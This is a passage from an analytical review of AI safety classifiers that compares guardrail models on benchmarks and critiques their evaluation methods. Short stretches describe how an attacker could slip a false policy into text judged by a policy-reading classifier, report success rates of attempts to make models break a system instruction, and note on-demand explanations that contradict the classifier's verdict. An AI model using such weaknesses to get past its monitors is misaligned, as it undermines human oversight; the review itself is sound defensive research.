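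The choice of benchmarks may help HaloGuard too. To make synthetic prompts sound natural, its generator imitated real ones, including prompts from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks. The developers kept the test portions out, but the classifier could still have learned their style. The larger HaloGuard has its biggest leads over the best rival on two of those four benchmarks, ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuard (7.3 points). Familiar style can't be the whole explanation, though, because HaloGuard also leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation data, which isn't among its listed sources, and trails by 3.4 points on Aegis even though Aegis is a listed source.

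On PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages, the advantage nearly disappears. The larger HaloGuard scores 88.0 and PolyGuard-Qwen 87.1. PolyGuardPrompts draws on the WildGuard collection, which is also on the report's list of texts that HaloGuard's generator imitated, although the report calls the test independent because it shares no English source with HaloGuard's data. On the developers' own multilingual data, the smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages. Its average on the seven benchmarks was 4.3%.

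The HaloGuard report gives inconsistent error rates for its larger model. One table has a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, while another has 3.5% and 9.6%. The smaller model's rates are 4.3% and 9.5%. The larger model catches more harm than the smaller one in the first table, but in the second it only raises fewer false alarms. The report therefore doesn't establish how robustness changes with size.

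The developers also reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent errors and concluded that 731 were mistakes in the benchmarks. Some of these are easy to accept, such as a request for a joke about men that a benchmark had labelled harmful. After correcting them, the developers put the smaller model's F1 at 95.3. But they judged the labels by the same constitution used to generate the training data, and they checked only cases where HaloGuard disagreed with the benchmark. Other classifiers' scores would probably also rise if their apparent errors were reviewed this way, so the corrected score isn't comparable with the uncorrected scores in the table.

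### Does it matter who wrote the examples?

Some studies have tested synthetic and human-written data within a single system. *ExpGuard* (2026), on a moderation model for specialised fields, reports what happened when its developers removed one source of training data at a time and retrained the model. Its scores for classifying prompts were:

| Training data | F1 on public benchmarks | F1 on ExpGuard's own test |
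|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| Without specialised texts | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Without texts from real use | 84.1 | 93.2 |
| Without human-written texts | 81.3 | 93.4 |

Removing the human-written texts lowered performance by 4.4 points on the public benchmarks and not at all on the developers' own test. Removing the specialised texts had almost the opposite effect. A constitutional classifier could likewise score very well on a test built around its constitution but lack something that human-written data would have given it. However, the developers didn't replace the texts they removed, so each of the smaller training sets had less data as well as less variety.

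The same problem affects an experiment with Roblox Guard 1.0, Roblox's moderation model. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes training one version on three public datasets alone and the full version on those datasets plus synthetic examples, with the same training parameters. This can show whether adding synthetic data to labelled data helps. To find out which kind of data is better, the developers would have had to train a third version on the synthetic data alone and match the number of examples.

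*PAM* (2025), on moderation filters for custom policies, comes a little closer to the bare-instruction control. Its baseline used data from a simpler generation process for each policy. But the baseline also used simpler fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

*PAM* also found that filters trained on the average score of three AI judges generally did better than filters trained on one judge's scores, except on a policy about medical advice. Better labels can therefore improve a classifier even if the texts stay the same, and a constitution might help by making labels more reliable.

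### Constitutions as instructions for labelling

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, studied that possibility at Cisco. They had AI models label existing conversations using a detailed constitution and measured how often the labels agreed, but they didn't train a classifier.

Their constitutions are much more detailed than Anthropic's lists of topics. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. Under it, a labeller should flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. It also includes worked examples and rulings on difficult cases. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI tool looks for the unclear passage in the constitution and proposes a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

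The study covered harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech. In the first experiment, people and AI models read the same constitutions and labelled 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. In the second, six models labelled conversations from WildChat twice, once with a paragraph-length definition and once with the constitution. Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 suspicious and 1,000 apparently harmless conversations per category, then weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful content is in real traffic. The table shows the number of disagreements about whether the user intended harm, per 1,000 conversations.

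| Comparison | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people with the constitution, HarmBench | 43.4 | 301.0 | 23.0 |
| Three AI models with the constitution, HarmBench | 37.9 | 84.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a paragraph, WildChat | 24.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the constitution, WildChat | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The models agreed with each other more often than the people did in every category, but the harassment gap is only about two of the 392 conversations. The gap for non-violent crime is much larger, and one rule may account for a good part of it. The constitution counts piracy as a crime, but in about 100 piracy cases, such as a request to download a film for free, three of the four annotators didn't flag it.

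The study's headline figure, a 57-fold reduction in disagreement, comes from the second experiment and is the largest reduction among many comparisons. Disagreements between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 on harassment labels fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. The smallest reduction was about 1.5-fold, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus on hateful content.

Agreement can also improve just because the labellers flag less. If one model flags 30 conversations in 1,000 and another flags 10, they must disagree on at least 20. If stricter rules reduce both to 2, they can disagree on at most 4, even if neither is ever right. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to the constitution's explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and abuse aimed at an AI. Those exclusions may well be correct, but they would increase agreement even if they weren't.

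The harassment constitution shows that consistent labels can still be wrong. Its first version excluded political criticism of public figures, so the labels missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that people considered harassment. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent damaging claims about named politicians. Later revisions raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.65, but the labels still missed 48% of those conversations. A classifier trained on them would learn the same gaps, and more consistent labels might make it learn them more thoroughly.

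Small models had trouble applying the rules. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, often because Nano flagged a harmful word without applying the exclusion that followed. This is a reason to have a large model apply the constitution once, during labelling, and train a small classifier on the results. Berlin and Swanda suggest using their labels this way but don't test it.

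Their method would make the missing comparison easier to run. An experimenter could label the same real conversations twice, once from a short definition and once from a constitution, and train the same model on each set. The texts and the model would be the same, so any difference between the classifiers would come from the labels. An independent panel would still have to label the test set.

The experiment would need a harm category in which labels often differ between sources. On HarmBench, Berlin and Swanda found that labels for non-violent crime differed in 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000, depending on which two sources they compared. For hate speech the range was only 3 to 20, perhaps partly because HarmBench has no hate speech category. With so few labels changed, the two classifiers would be almost identical, and comparing them would show very little about the value of a constitution.

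## Do classifiers that read the policy at run time beat fixed ones?

Policy-conditioned classifiers do better when the rules change because they need no retraining. Whether they catch more attacks when the rules stay the same is much less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on enough good labels can do better than its own gpt-oss-safeguard. Other researchers have found that some policy-conditioned classifiers change their verdicts when the rules are reordered.

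### What happens when a rule changes

Suppose a company lets its AI agents store customer data for 90 days, then cuts the limit to 30. A request to store data for 60 days now breaks the rules, but a fixed classifier would give it the same score as before until its developers relabelled the affected examples and retrained it. With a policy-conditioned classifier, the operator changes "90" to "30" in the prompt, and the new limit applies from the next request, provided the classifier interprets it correctly.

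OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. When the company launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Adjusting a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier, but safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

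### How gpt-oss-safeguard performed

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for two kinds of test. In the first, the model received several policies at once and had to classify each text under all of them. An answer counted as correct only if every label matched, so a classifier that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent.

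The second kind of test used a single F1 score on two public datasets. One was the moderation set that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, which the models classified under OpenAI's internal policies. The other was ToxicChat, a collection of queries to a chatbot, for which OpenAI wrote a short policy by hand.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
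| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The most informative comparison is between each safeguard model and the gpt-oss model of the same size from which OpenAI made it. The extra training raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. The gains on the public datasets were between 2.5 and 4.2 points. So training a model to apply policies helps most when it has several policies to keep apart. On the public datasets, the smaller safeguard model did as well as the larger one.

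Neither test included a conventional classifier. Inan and colleagues had earlier scored OpenAI's moderation classifier on the 2022 set, but they used a different measure, so their figure can't be compared with these results. OpenAI's only evidence on this question is a statement in its limitations section that it has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. OpenAI gives no figures, but the statement is more credible than a favourable one would be because it counts against the company's own product.

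The other limitation is that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and compute to run on all of a platform's content. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner evaluates, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues.

### One image under two policies

A better test of policy-following is to keep the content fixed and change the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called PolicyShiftBench. It has 2,000 test cases but only 265 images, because each image appears with several policies. The policies cover seven kinds of risk, such as nudity and privacy, in settings that range from medical education to strict family protection.

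Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed exposed skin or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then labeled the images by applying each policy's rules to those facts, so an image's label can change only if the policy changes.

The Policy Shift Score measures whether a classifier changes its verdict on an image when the policy changes. For example, a medical nudity policy permits a medical textbook's photograph of an unclothed patient, and a family-safe policy blocks it. A classifier gets credit for this pair of policies only if it passes the photograph under the first and blocks it under the second. If it blocks the photograph both times, it is right half the time but scores zero. An image grouped with two permitting policies and three blocking ones yields six pairs, so a classifier that gets only one of the blocking policies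 wrong loses two pairs and scores 4/6. The final score is the average over all such groups.

A fixed classifier must score zero, since it gives the same answer for an image whatever the policy. Independent coin flips would average 25%. The table shows results averaged over the benchmark's two halves, one with policies like those Song and colleagues used in training and one with new policies.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per case |
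|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 231 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% | 278 ms |
| SafeGuard-VL, 7B | 53.4% | 51.0% | 4.0% | 154 ms |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% | 273 ms |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 49.4% | 27.4% | 540 ms |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 5,964 ms |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% | 164 ms |

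Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a respectable F1 but barely adapts when the policy changes. On a test where about half the cases are violations, a model that blocks everything gets an F1 of about 67%, and this model seems to block nearly everything. SafeGuard-VL also fails, which is more surprising because Piao and colleagues built it to adapt to new policies. Having a policy in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it.

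PolicyShiftGuard started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so those two rows match in model size but not in training. It is also faster than the original because its answers are only a few tokens long. Song and colleagues trained it in two stages. The first taught it to follow policies that appeared in random order. The second used pairs of prompts with the same image, one under a blocking policy (q⁺) and one under a permitting policy (q⁻), and added this term to the loss:

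L_pair = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the margin by which the scores under the two policies should differ. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the loss is 0.7. The model can reduce the loss only by widening the gap between the scores, so raising both by the same amount doesn't help.

A controlled test supports this design. After the first stage, the 7B model had an average F1 of 72.9%. Further training on the paired examples reduced this to 59.2% without the pair loss and raised it to 76.9% with the loss. Both runs used the same model and examples, so the difference came from the pair loss.

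PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 86.3% on familiar kinds of policy to 69.9% on new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 78.3%. PolicyShiftGuard still led on the Policy Shift Score, 70.4% to 55.9%. An operator who writes an unusual policy might therefore get more correct verdicts overall from the general model, though its average delay was about 36 times as long.

### A small model against larger ones

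Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, tested whether a small model could check if web agents, AI systems that click through websites for a user, had followed a given rule. Their benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, has about 60,000 pairs, each matching a record of an agent's actions with a short rule, such as not clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. The agent broke the rule in 42.4% of the pairs. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model, PolicyGuard-4B, on part of the data and compared it with models not trained on it.

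| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Time per case | Operations per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 87.6% | 22.5 ms | 2.57 trillion |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (its starting point) | 69.0% | 53.5% | 25.6 ms | About the same |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 89.6% | 87.7% | 51.3 ms | 7.87 trillion |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 90.5% | 88.8% | 305 ms | 45.73 trillion |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 42.5% | 59.5% | 164.8 ms | Not given |

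PolicyGuard-4B came within half a point of the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy with about one eighteenth of the operations. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, the operation counts correspond to inputs of only about 325 tokens. Each case has a single short rule, so reading the policy takes little compute here.

An AI model produced most of the labels, and people who relabelled 287 cases agreed with it on 89.8% of them, so small differences between models that all score about 90% could easily reflect labelling errors. Wen and colleagues put no agent record in both the training and test sets, but each rule appears with about 27 records on average, so many rules probably appeared in both. In a stricter test, they held out one type of website at a time. Accuracy averaged 90.8% on the unfamiliar sites and 93.3% on the familiar ones, which suggests that the model had learned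 something more general than the particular rules.

Llama Guard 3's accuracy is almost exactly the share of violations, which is what a classifier would get by flagging everything. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing and scored 57.5%. Neither result is much evidence about robustness, because Meta trained these models to recognise harms such as violence and crime, not actions such as clicking "Delete" too soon. A fair test of the fixed design would involve retraining Llama Guard on the same examples as PolicyGuard-4B.

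### The right definition or the better classifier?

The same problem arises less obviously with jailbreaks. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) compared gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with several trained classifiers, including WildGuard, a fixed classifier for prompts and answers. Their own system, also called CourtGuard, needs no training. It retrieves relevant passages from policy documents, then prompts one copy of a model to argue that an answer is dangerous, another to argue that it is acceptable, and a third to give a verdict.

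| Classifier | Average accuracy, eight benchmarks | Accuracy, attack set | Attacks caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 88.5% | 94.2% | 15.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82% | 91.9% | 90.1% | 6.9% |
| CourtGuard, one round of debate | 86% | 91.8% | 95.7% | 10.9% |

WildGuard led gpt-oss-safeguard on the eight benchmarks, but most of that gap came from BeaverTails, where WildGuard scored 80% and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 57%. On the other seven, WildGuard's average lead was about one point. gpt-oss-safeguard did better than WildGuard on a separate set of answers to nine kinds of attack, which three people had labelled using a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry group. Suleymanov and colleagues say they had expected gpt-oss-safeguard to do well there because its prompt followed the same policy.

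WildGuard caught more of the attacks than gpt-oss-safeguard, but gpt-oss-safeguard had higher accuracy because it flagged less than half as many harmless answers. The study ran each classifier at its default setting, so either one might have caught more at a matched false-positive rate.

The policy's wording can matter as much as the model. Adding OpenAI's usage policies to the MLCommons policy raised CourtGuard's accuracy on one 300-item benchmark from 84.0% to 88.7%, with the same underlying model and number of debate rounds. On ToxicChat, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an F1 of 79.9% in OpenAI's test but only 32% in CourtGuard's. The policy isn't the only possible explanation for that gap, because the samples differed and the two teams may have screened different parts of the conversations. Still, a published score for a policy-conditioned classifier applies to the model with one particular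 policy, so an operator with a different policy shouldn't expect the same result.

CourtGuard also tested an unrelated subject by swapping in Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. Both CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, and the ordinary gpt-oss-20b classified 86 correctly. The sample is too small to show whether any of the three is better. The comparison did not include a fixed classifier, and one trained to detect dangerous content could not be expected to recognise vandalism.

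### When the order of the rules matters

Reordering a list of rules doesn't change what it prohibits, so it shouldn't change any verdicts. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this on the GuardSet-X benchmark with four models that receive policies in their prompts, including DynaGuard, a classifier trained specifically for user-defined policies.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, reordered | Verdicts that stayed consistent |
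|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 points of accuracy, the most of the four models. Two of the models didn't lose any, but GuardReasoner's gain of 6.4 points is no more reassuring than a loss, since the order shouldn't have affected accuracy. DynaGuard's verdicts were more consistent than those of the ordinary Qwen3-4B, but when they changed, they mostly changed for the worse.

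In a second test, Li and colleagues took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B answered "safe" in 36% of cases, Qwen3-4B in 64%, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning in 82%. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training had reduced DynaGuard-8B's ability to follow a policy. They may be right, but Qwen3-4B missed most violations even with the full list (its F1 was 26.9%), so its higher score may partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe" regardless of the policy.

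These are weaknesses, because the classifier had the correct policy and still based its verdict on something else. But they aren't quite the same as vulnerability to attack, because the operator decides the order of the rules and an attacker normally can't change it.

A classifier that follows written instructions could be vulnerable to a jailbreak that includes a false policy, because an attacker can put instructions in the text it judges. A fixed classifier that only computes a score has no instructions to override, although attackers can fool it in other ways. OpenAI measured a related weakness when it tested its models as chatbots, a use it doesn't recommend for the safeguard models. A system message told the model not to say a certain phrase, and the user's message tried to make the model say it. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b resisted 63.9% of these attempts, compared with 51.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.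 Among the larger models, the ordinary one resisted 78.0% and the safeguard one 72.8%. OpenAI doesn't know why the safeguard models did worse.

### Making the classifier use the rules

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, called Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), has several parts:

1. A large model writes out reasoning for each training example. It first works out what the user wants, then which rules apply, and then gives a verdict.
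2. An unsafe verdict has to name the numbers of the broken rules, so the model can't just respond to a general impression of danger.
3. The training data pair the examples with varied policy lists, which makes it harder for the model to rely on a rule's position or memorise its wording.
4. A smaller model learns to do the first two stages of reasoning without writing them out. It feeds its internal state back in as the next input, in place of a word, ten times in all. Training pushes its internal state just before the verdict towards that of a teacher model that did write out its reasoning.

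The table compares LPG with other models on GuardSet-X and on a harder version of DynaBench, the benchmark that accompanies DynaGuard. Li and colleagues made the harder version by shuffling DynaBench's policy lists and adding cases with the violated rule removed.

| Model | GuardSet-X accuracy | Harder DynaBench accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8,383 ms |
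| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 232 ms |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1,296 ms |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 748 ms |

LPG's large lead on GuardSet-X is partly due to training on examples from that source. DynaBench is a fairer comparison because both LPG and DynaGuard trained on it. There, LPG beat the DynaGuard model of the same size by 12.7 points but took about three times as long on average. It beat the eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard by only 0.4 points, a difference too small to be meaningful. A version of LPG trained on the same data but without hidden reasoning steps scored 68.1%, so those steps account for about four points.

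On PolicyGuardBench, which neither model had trained on, LPG-4B had an F1 of 77.9% and DynaGuard-4B had 77.0%. PolicyGuard-4B, which had trained on data from that benchmark, scored 87.6% in Wen and colleagues' study. If the test portions were comparable, the model trained on this kind of policy scored about ten points higher than models of the same size that can read any policy. That fits OpenAI's remark about dedicated classifiers.

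### Two recent designs

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes a classifier for text and images whose training data included about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples with images. For some of these, the developers narrowed a rule, added an exemption or widened its scope, and relabelled the same content under the edited rule. On 2,000 test cases with changing rules, the version that writes out its check of each rule was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

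To save time, SingGuard can stop early. It first produces "safe" or "unsafe" and calculates its confidence in that answer:

confidence = p(answer) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)]

If the model's confidence in its verdict reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the model checks the rules one at a time. This is risky when a rule changes, because a model that relies on its old training might be confident in a wrong verdict and skip the check that could have corrected it.

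*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay differently. Its two-billion-parameter classifier produces scores without generating text. Policies are arranged in a tree with 73 end points, and the classifier first follows the tree to the relevant policy so it doesn't have to read all the others. It chose the correct path 93.1% of the time.

Across 7,033 cases, Jev-Guard was 93.7% accurate and a text-generating classifier built from the same base model was 93.4% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Their median times were 58 and 514 milliseconds, excluding the search through the tree. A complete review, including a separate check on whether the agent has permission to act, averaged 240 milliseconds. But in content moderation, the area closest to jailbreak filtering, Jev-Guard made about 59 errors in 2,180 cases and the text-generating model made about 2.

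Hu and colleagues then edited the rules without retraining Jev-Guard, for example by cutting a data storage limit from 90 days to 30. They chose 30 cases whose correct verdict changed and 30 whose correct verdict stayed the same. One of the classifier's two outputs chooses between "compliant" and "violation". It was right both before and after the edit in 21 of the 30 changed cases and got all the unchanged ones right. The other output chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". It got all the changed cases right but only 24 of the unchanged ones, because it kept flagging six requests to store data for 14 days, which the rules allowed. An operator who checked only the changed cases would have picked the second output and missed its false alarms.

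### What the comparisons held equal

| Comparison | Model size | Training data | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard and gpt-oss | Matched | Safeguard models had extra training | Not reported |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Matched | Not matched | 164 and 273 ms |
| PolicyGuard-4B and Llama 3.3 | 4 and 70 billion | Only PolicyGuard trained on the task | 22.5 and 305 ms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and WildGuard | Not matched | Not matched | Not matched |
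| LPG-4B and DynaGuard-4B | Matched | Partly shared | 748 and 232 ms |
| SingGuard and Qwen3-VL-8B | Similar | Not matched | Not matched |
| Jev-Guard and the text-generating classifier | Matched | Not matched | 58 and 514 ms |

Most of these comparisons are between policy-conditioned models. When they include a fixed classifier, they usually test it on rules it wasn't trained on. The studies also mainly report accuracy and F1 at default settings, so they can't show which design would catch more attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

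Nobody has published how many labelled examples a fixed classifier needs, after a change of policy, to catch up with a classifier that reads the new policy in its prompt. An experiment could measure this by training a fixed classifier from the same base model on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or more examples labelled under the new policy. At each size, it would compare the two classifiers on the same jailbreaks, at the same false-positive rate and with the same compute per exchange. OpenAI's remark suggests that the fixed classifier would be ahead by the time it had tens of thousands of labels. Knowing how many labels it needs would help an operator decide whether to relabel and retrain after a change of policy or just edit the prompt.

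## Is the budget better spent on reasoning?

A classifier can give its verdict immediately, write out its reasoning first, or do extra processing in its internal states without producing text (latent reasoning). On familiar rules, written reasoning adds about one to two points of F1, and training on written explanations can provide some of that gain even if the classifier writes none in use. Written reasoning can help much more when a new policy contradicts the rules the classifier learned. Latent reasoning has matched written reasoning on standard benchmarks in a fraction of the time, but its results on jailbreaks are mixed.

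### The same model with and without written reasoning

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained classifiers that differed mainly in whether they wrote out their reasoning. All started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and answers labelled for harm. One classifier learned to give the labels directly. The others learned to write an explanation first, about 300 tokens long on average. The explanations they trained on came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which was given each example with its correct labels and asked to explain them.

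The team used two tests of custom policies as well as standard safety benchmarks. DynaGuardrail (not to be confused with the DynaGuard classifier) covers AI safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection. CoSA's policies are written for particular settings, such as a game that allows slurs, and can contradict the rules in the training data. The table shows F1 scores.

| Variant | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
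|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 83.2% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Full reasoning | 84.1% | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 training examples | 84.2% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 84.7% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 84.6% | 87.0% | 86.5% |

Full reasoning scored 6.4 points higher on CoSA and less than a point higher on the other two. The biggest gain was in the game setting, where F1 rose from 72.0% to 86.5%. On the standard benchmarks, the small average gain combines large changes in both directions. Reasoning raised the score by 6.9 points on OpenAI's moderation data but lowered it by 4.2 points on the answers in Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset. Each score averages four runs of a trained classifier, which doesn't capture variation between training runs, so gaps of a point or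 less may be due to chance.

Cutting the explanation to one sentence, about 15 tokens, had no effect on the standard average but lost most of the gain on CoSA. Without reasoning, the classifier took an average of 19 milliseconds per item. One sentence of reasoning added 35% to that time, and full reasoning added 171%.

The classifier trained in both modes learned from explanations for half of its examples and labels alone for the other half, with a marker in the prompt to select the mode. With reasoning off, it beat the ordinary classifier by 1.5 points on the standard benchmarks while using the same compute at inference. Turning reasoning on added nothing on those benchmarks but gained 3.3 points on CoSA. Training on explanations evidently helped, but generating them at inference mattered mainly when the policy was unfamiliar, which is the situation OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for.

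Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the main tests with Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google. Reasoning raised its standard average from 80.7% to 83.0%. The version trained in both modes reached only 81.6% with reasoning off, so writing the explanation mattered more for this model. But the CoSA gain shrank to 1.9 points, and the DynaGuardrail score fell by 1.4 points. The large advantage on contradictory policies may therefore depend on the model.

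The team also concluded that reasoning classifiers need less data, because training on 5,000 examples worked as well as training on the full set. But they reported no results for a classifier without reasoning trained on 5,000 examples, and it might also have done as well as one trained on the full set.

### GuardReasoner and its baselines

Most later work uses GuardReasoner as a baseline. It predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 127,000 examples with explanations written by GPT-4o, then ran a second round of training that concentrated on examples it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

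Its developers also trained label-only classifiers on the same source datasets. At eight billion parameters, the label-only version averaged 67.5% over the three tasks, and the reasoning version averaged 83.3% before its second round of training. Reasoning probably explains only part of this 16-point gap, because another label-only classifier, trained on just one of the four datasets, averaged 78.9%. Something about mixing the datasets had hurt the baseline, mostly in detecting refusals, where F1 was 87.7% with one dataset and 56.6% with all four. In detecting harmful answers, the mixed label-only classifier scored 79.8% and the reasoning version 80.0%.

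### How a classifier can reason without text

When a language model processes a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the model uses to predict the next token. In written reasoning, the model picks one token and takes that as its next input, while in latent reasoning it takes the hidden state instead. A hidden state can carry more information than a single token, and a few latent steps can replace hundreds of tokens.

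Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, used this method to build CoLaGuard:

1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on GuardReasoner's data to write an explanation and then its verdicts.
2. They removed the first step of each explanation, put a latent step in its place, and trained the model again.
3. They replaced one more written step in each round until there were six latent steps, and then removed any text that remained.
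4. In use, the model reads the exchange, runs the six latent steps and writes its verdicts on the prompt and the answer.

Training adjusts the latent steps, which have no target text of their own, only according to how well they help the model predict the rest of the explanation and the verdicts.

One difficulty is that a language model learns to receive words, and a hidden state looks different from the numbers that represent a word. CoLaGuard therefore uses a mixture:

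next input = α × h + (1 − α) × e

Here h is the hidden state and e is an average of the vectors for the most likely next words, weighted by their probabilities. The weight α starts at 1 and falls to 0.6 during training, and a small extra network adjusts the result. The classifier's average F1 was 81.8% with the plain hidden state and 83.8% with the mixture, the same as a version of GuardReasoner without the second round of training. CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per query and GuardReasoner took 4,408.

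Sai and colleagues also ran the finished model with fewer latent steps. Its F1 was 80.9% with none, 82.3% with two, 82.4% with four and 83.8% with six, while the running time rose from 236 to 342 milliseconds. The steps affect the verdict, but this model was trained to use six, so the 2.9-point drop from removing them probably overstates their advantage over a classifier trained without them.

### RealGuard against GuardReasoner and CoLaGuard

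*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that feeds hidden states back in the same way but varies the number of steps. After each step, the model calculates the probability that its reasoning is finished. It stops once that probability exceeds 0.7, or after six steps. The eight-billion-parameter version averages only 1.6 steps.

The team timed all three classifiers on the same benchmarks. The last column counts output tokens plus latent steps.

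| Classifier, 8B | F1, requests | F1, answers | Time per input | Tokens and latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 80.98% | 80.98% | 792 ms | 285 |
| CoLaGuard | 79.39% | 81.66% | 59 ms | 19 |
| RealGuard | 82.82% | 81.60% | 57 ms | 16 |

RealGuard beat GuardReasoner on requests by 1.84 points and was about 14 times as fast. RealGuard beat CoLaGuard only on requests, but it also detects refusals, which CoLaGuard doesn't do.

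RealGuard started from a finished GuardReasoner model, so it had more training in total. To check whether this explained the gain, Liu, Li and colleagues trained other versions from the same starting point. At eight billion parameters, RealGuard averaged 85.0% over the three tasks, compared with 83.6% for a version that continued to write explanations and 83.0% for one trained on labels alone. Extra training therefore can't account for RealGuard's lead, though these figures come from single runs. The label-only version had learned to reason before its training on labels, so it isn't quite a conventional classifier.

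An explanation can still be useful to a person who reviews the verdict. RealGuard uses a separate one-billion-parameter model to explain verdicts on request, which takes about 245 milliseconds. The explanation may not reflect how the classifier reached its decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that a person checked 100 explanations produced on request by the paper's latent classifier, LR-Guard. In 15 of them, the reasoning pointed to a different verdict from the classifier's.

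### Equal time and equal operations give different winners

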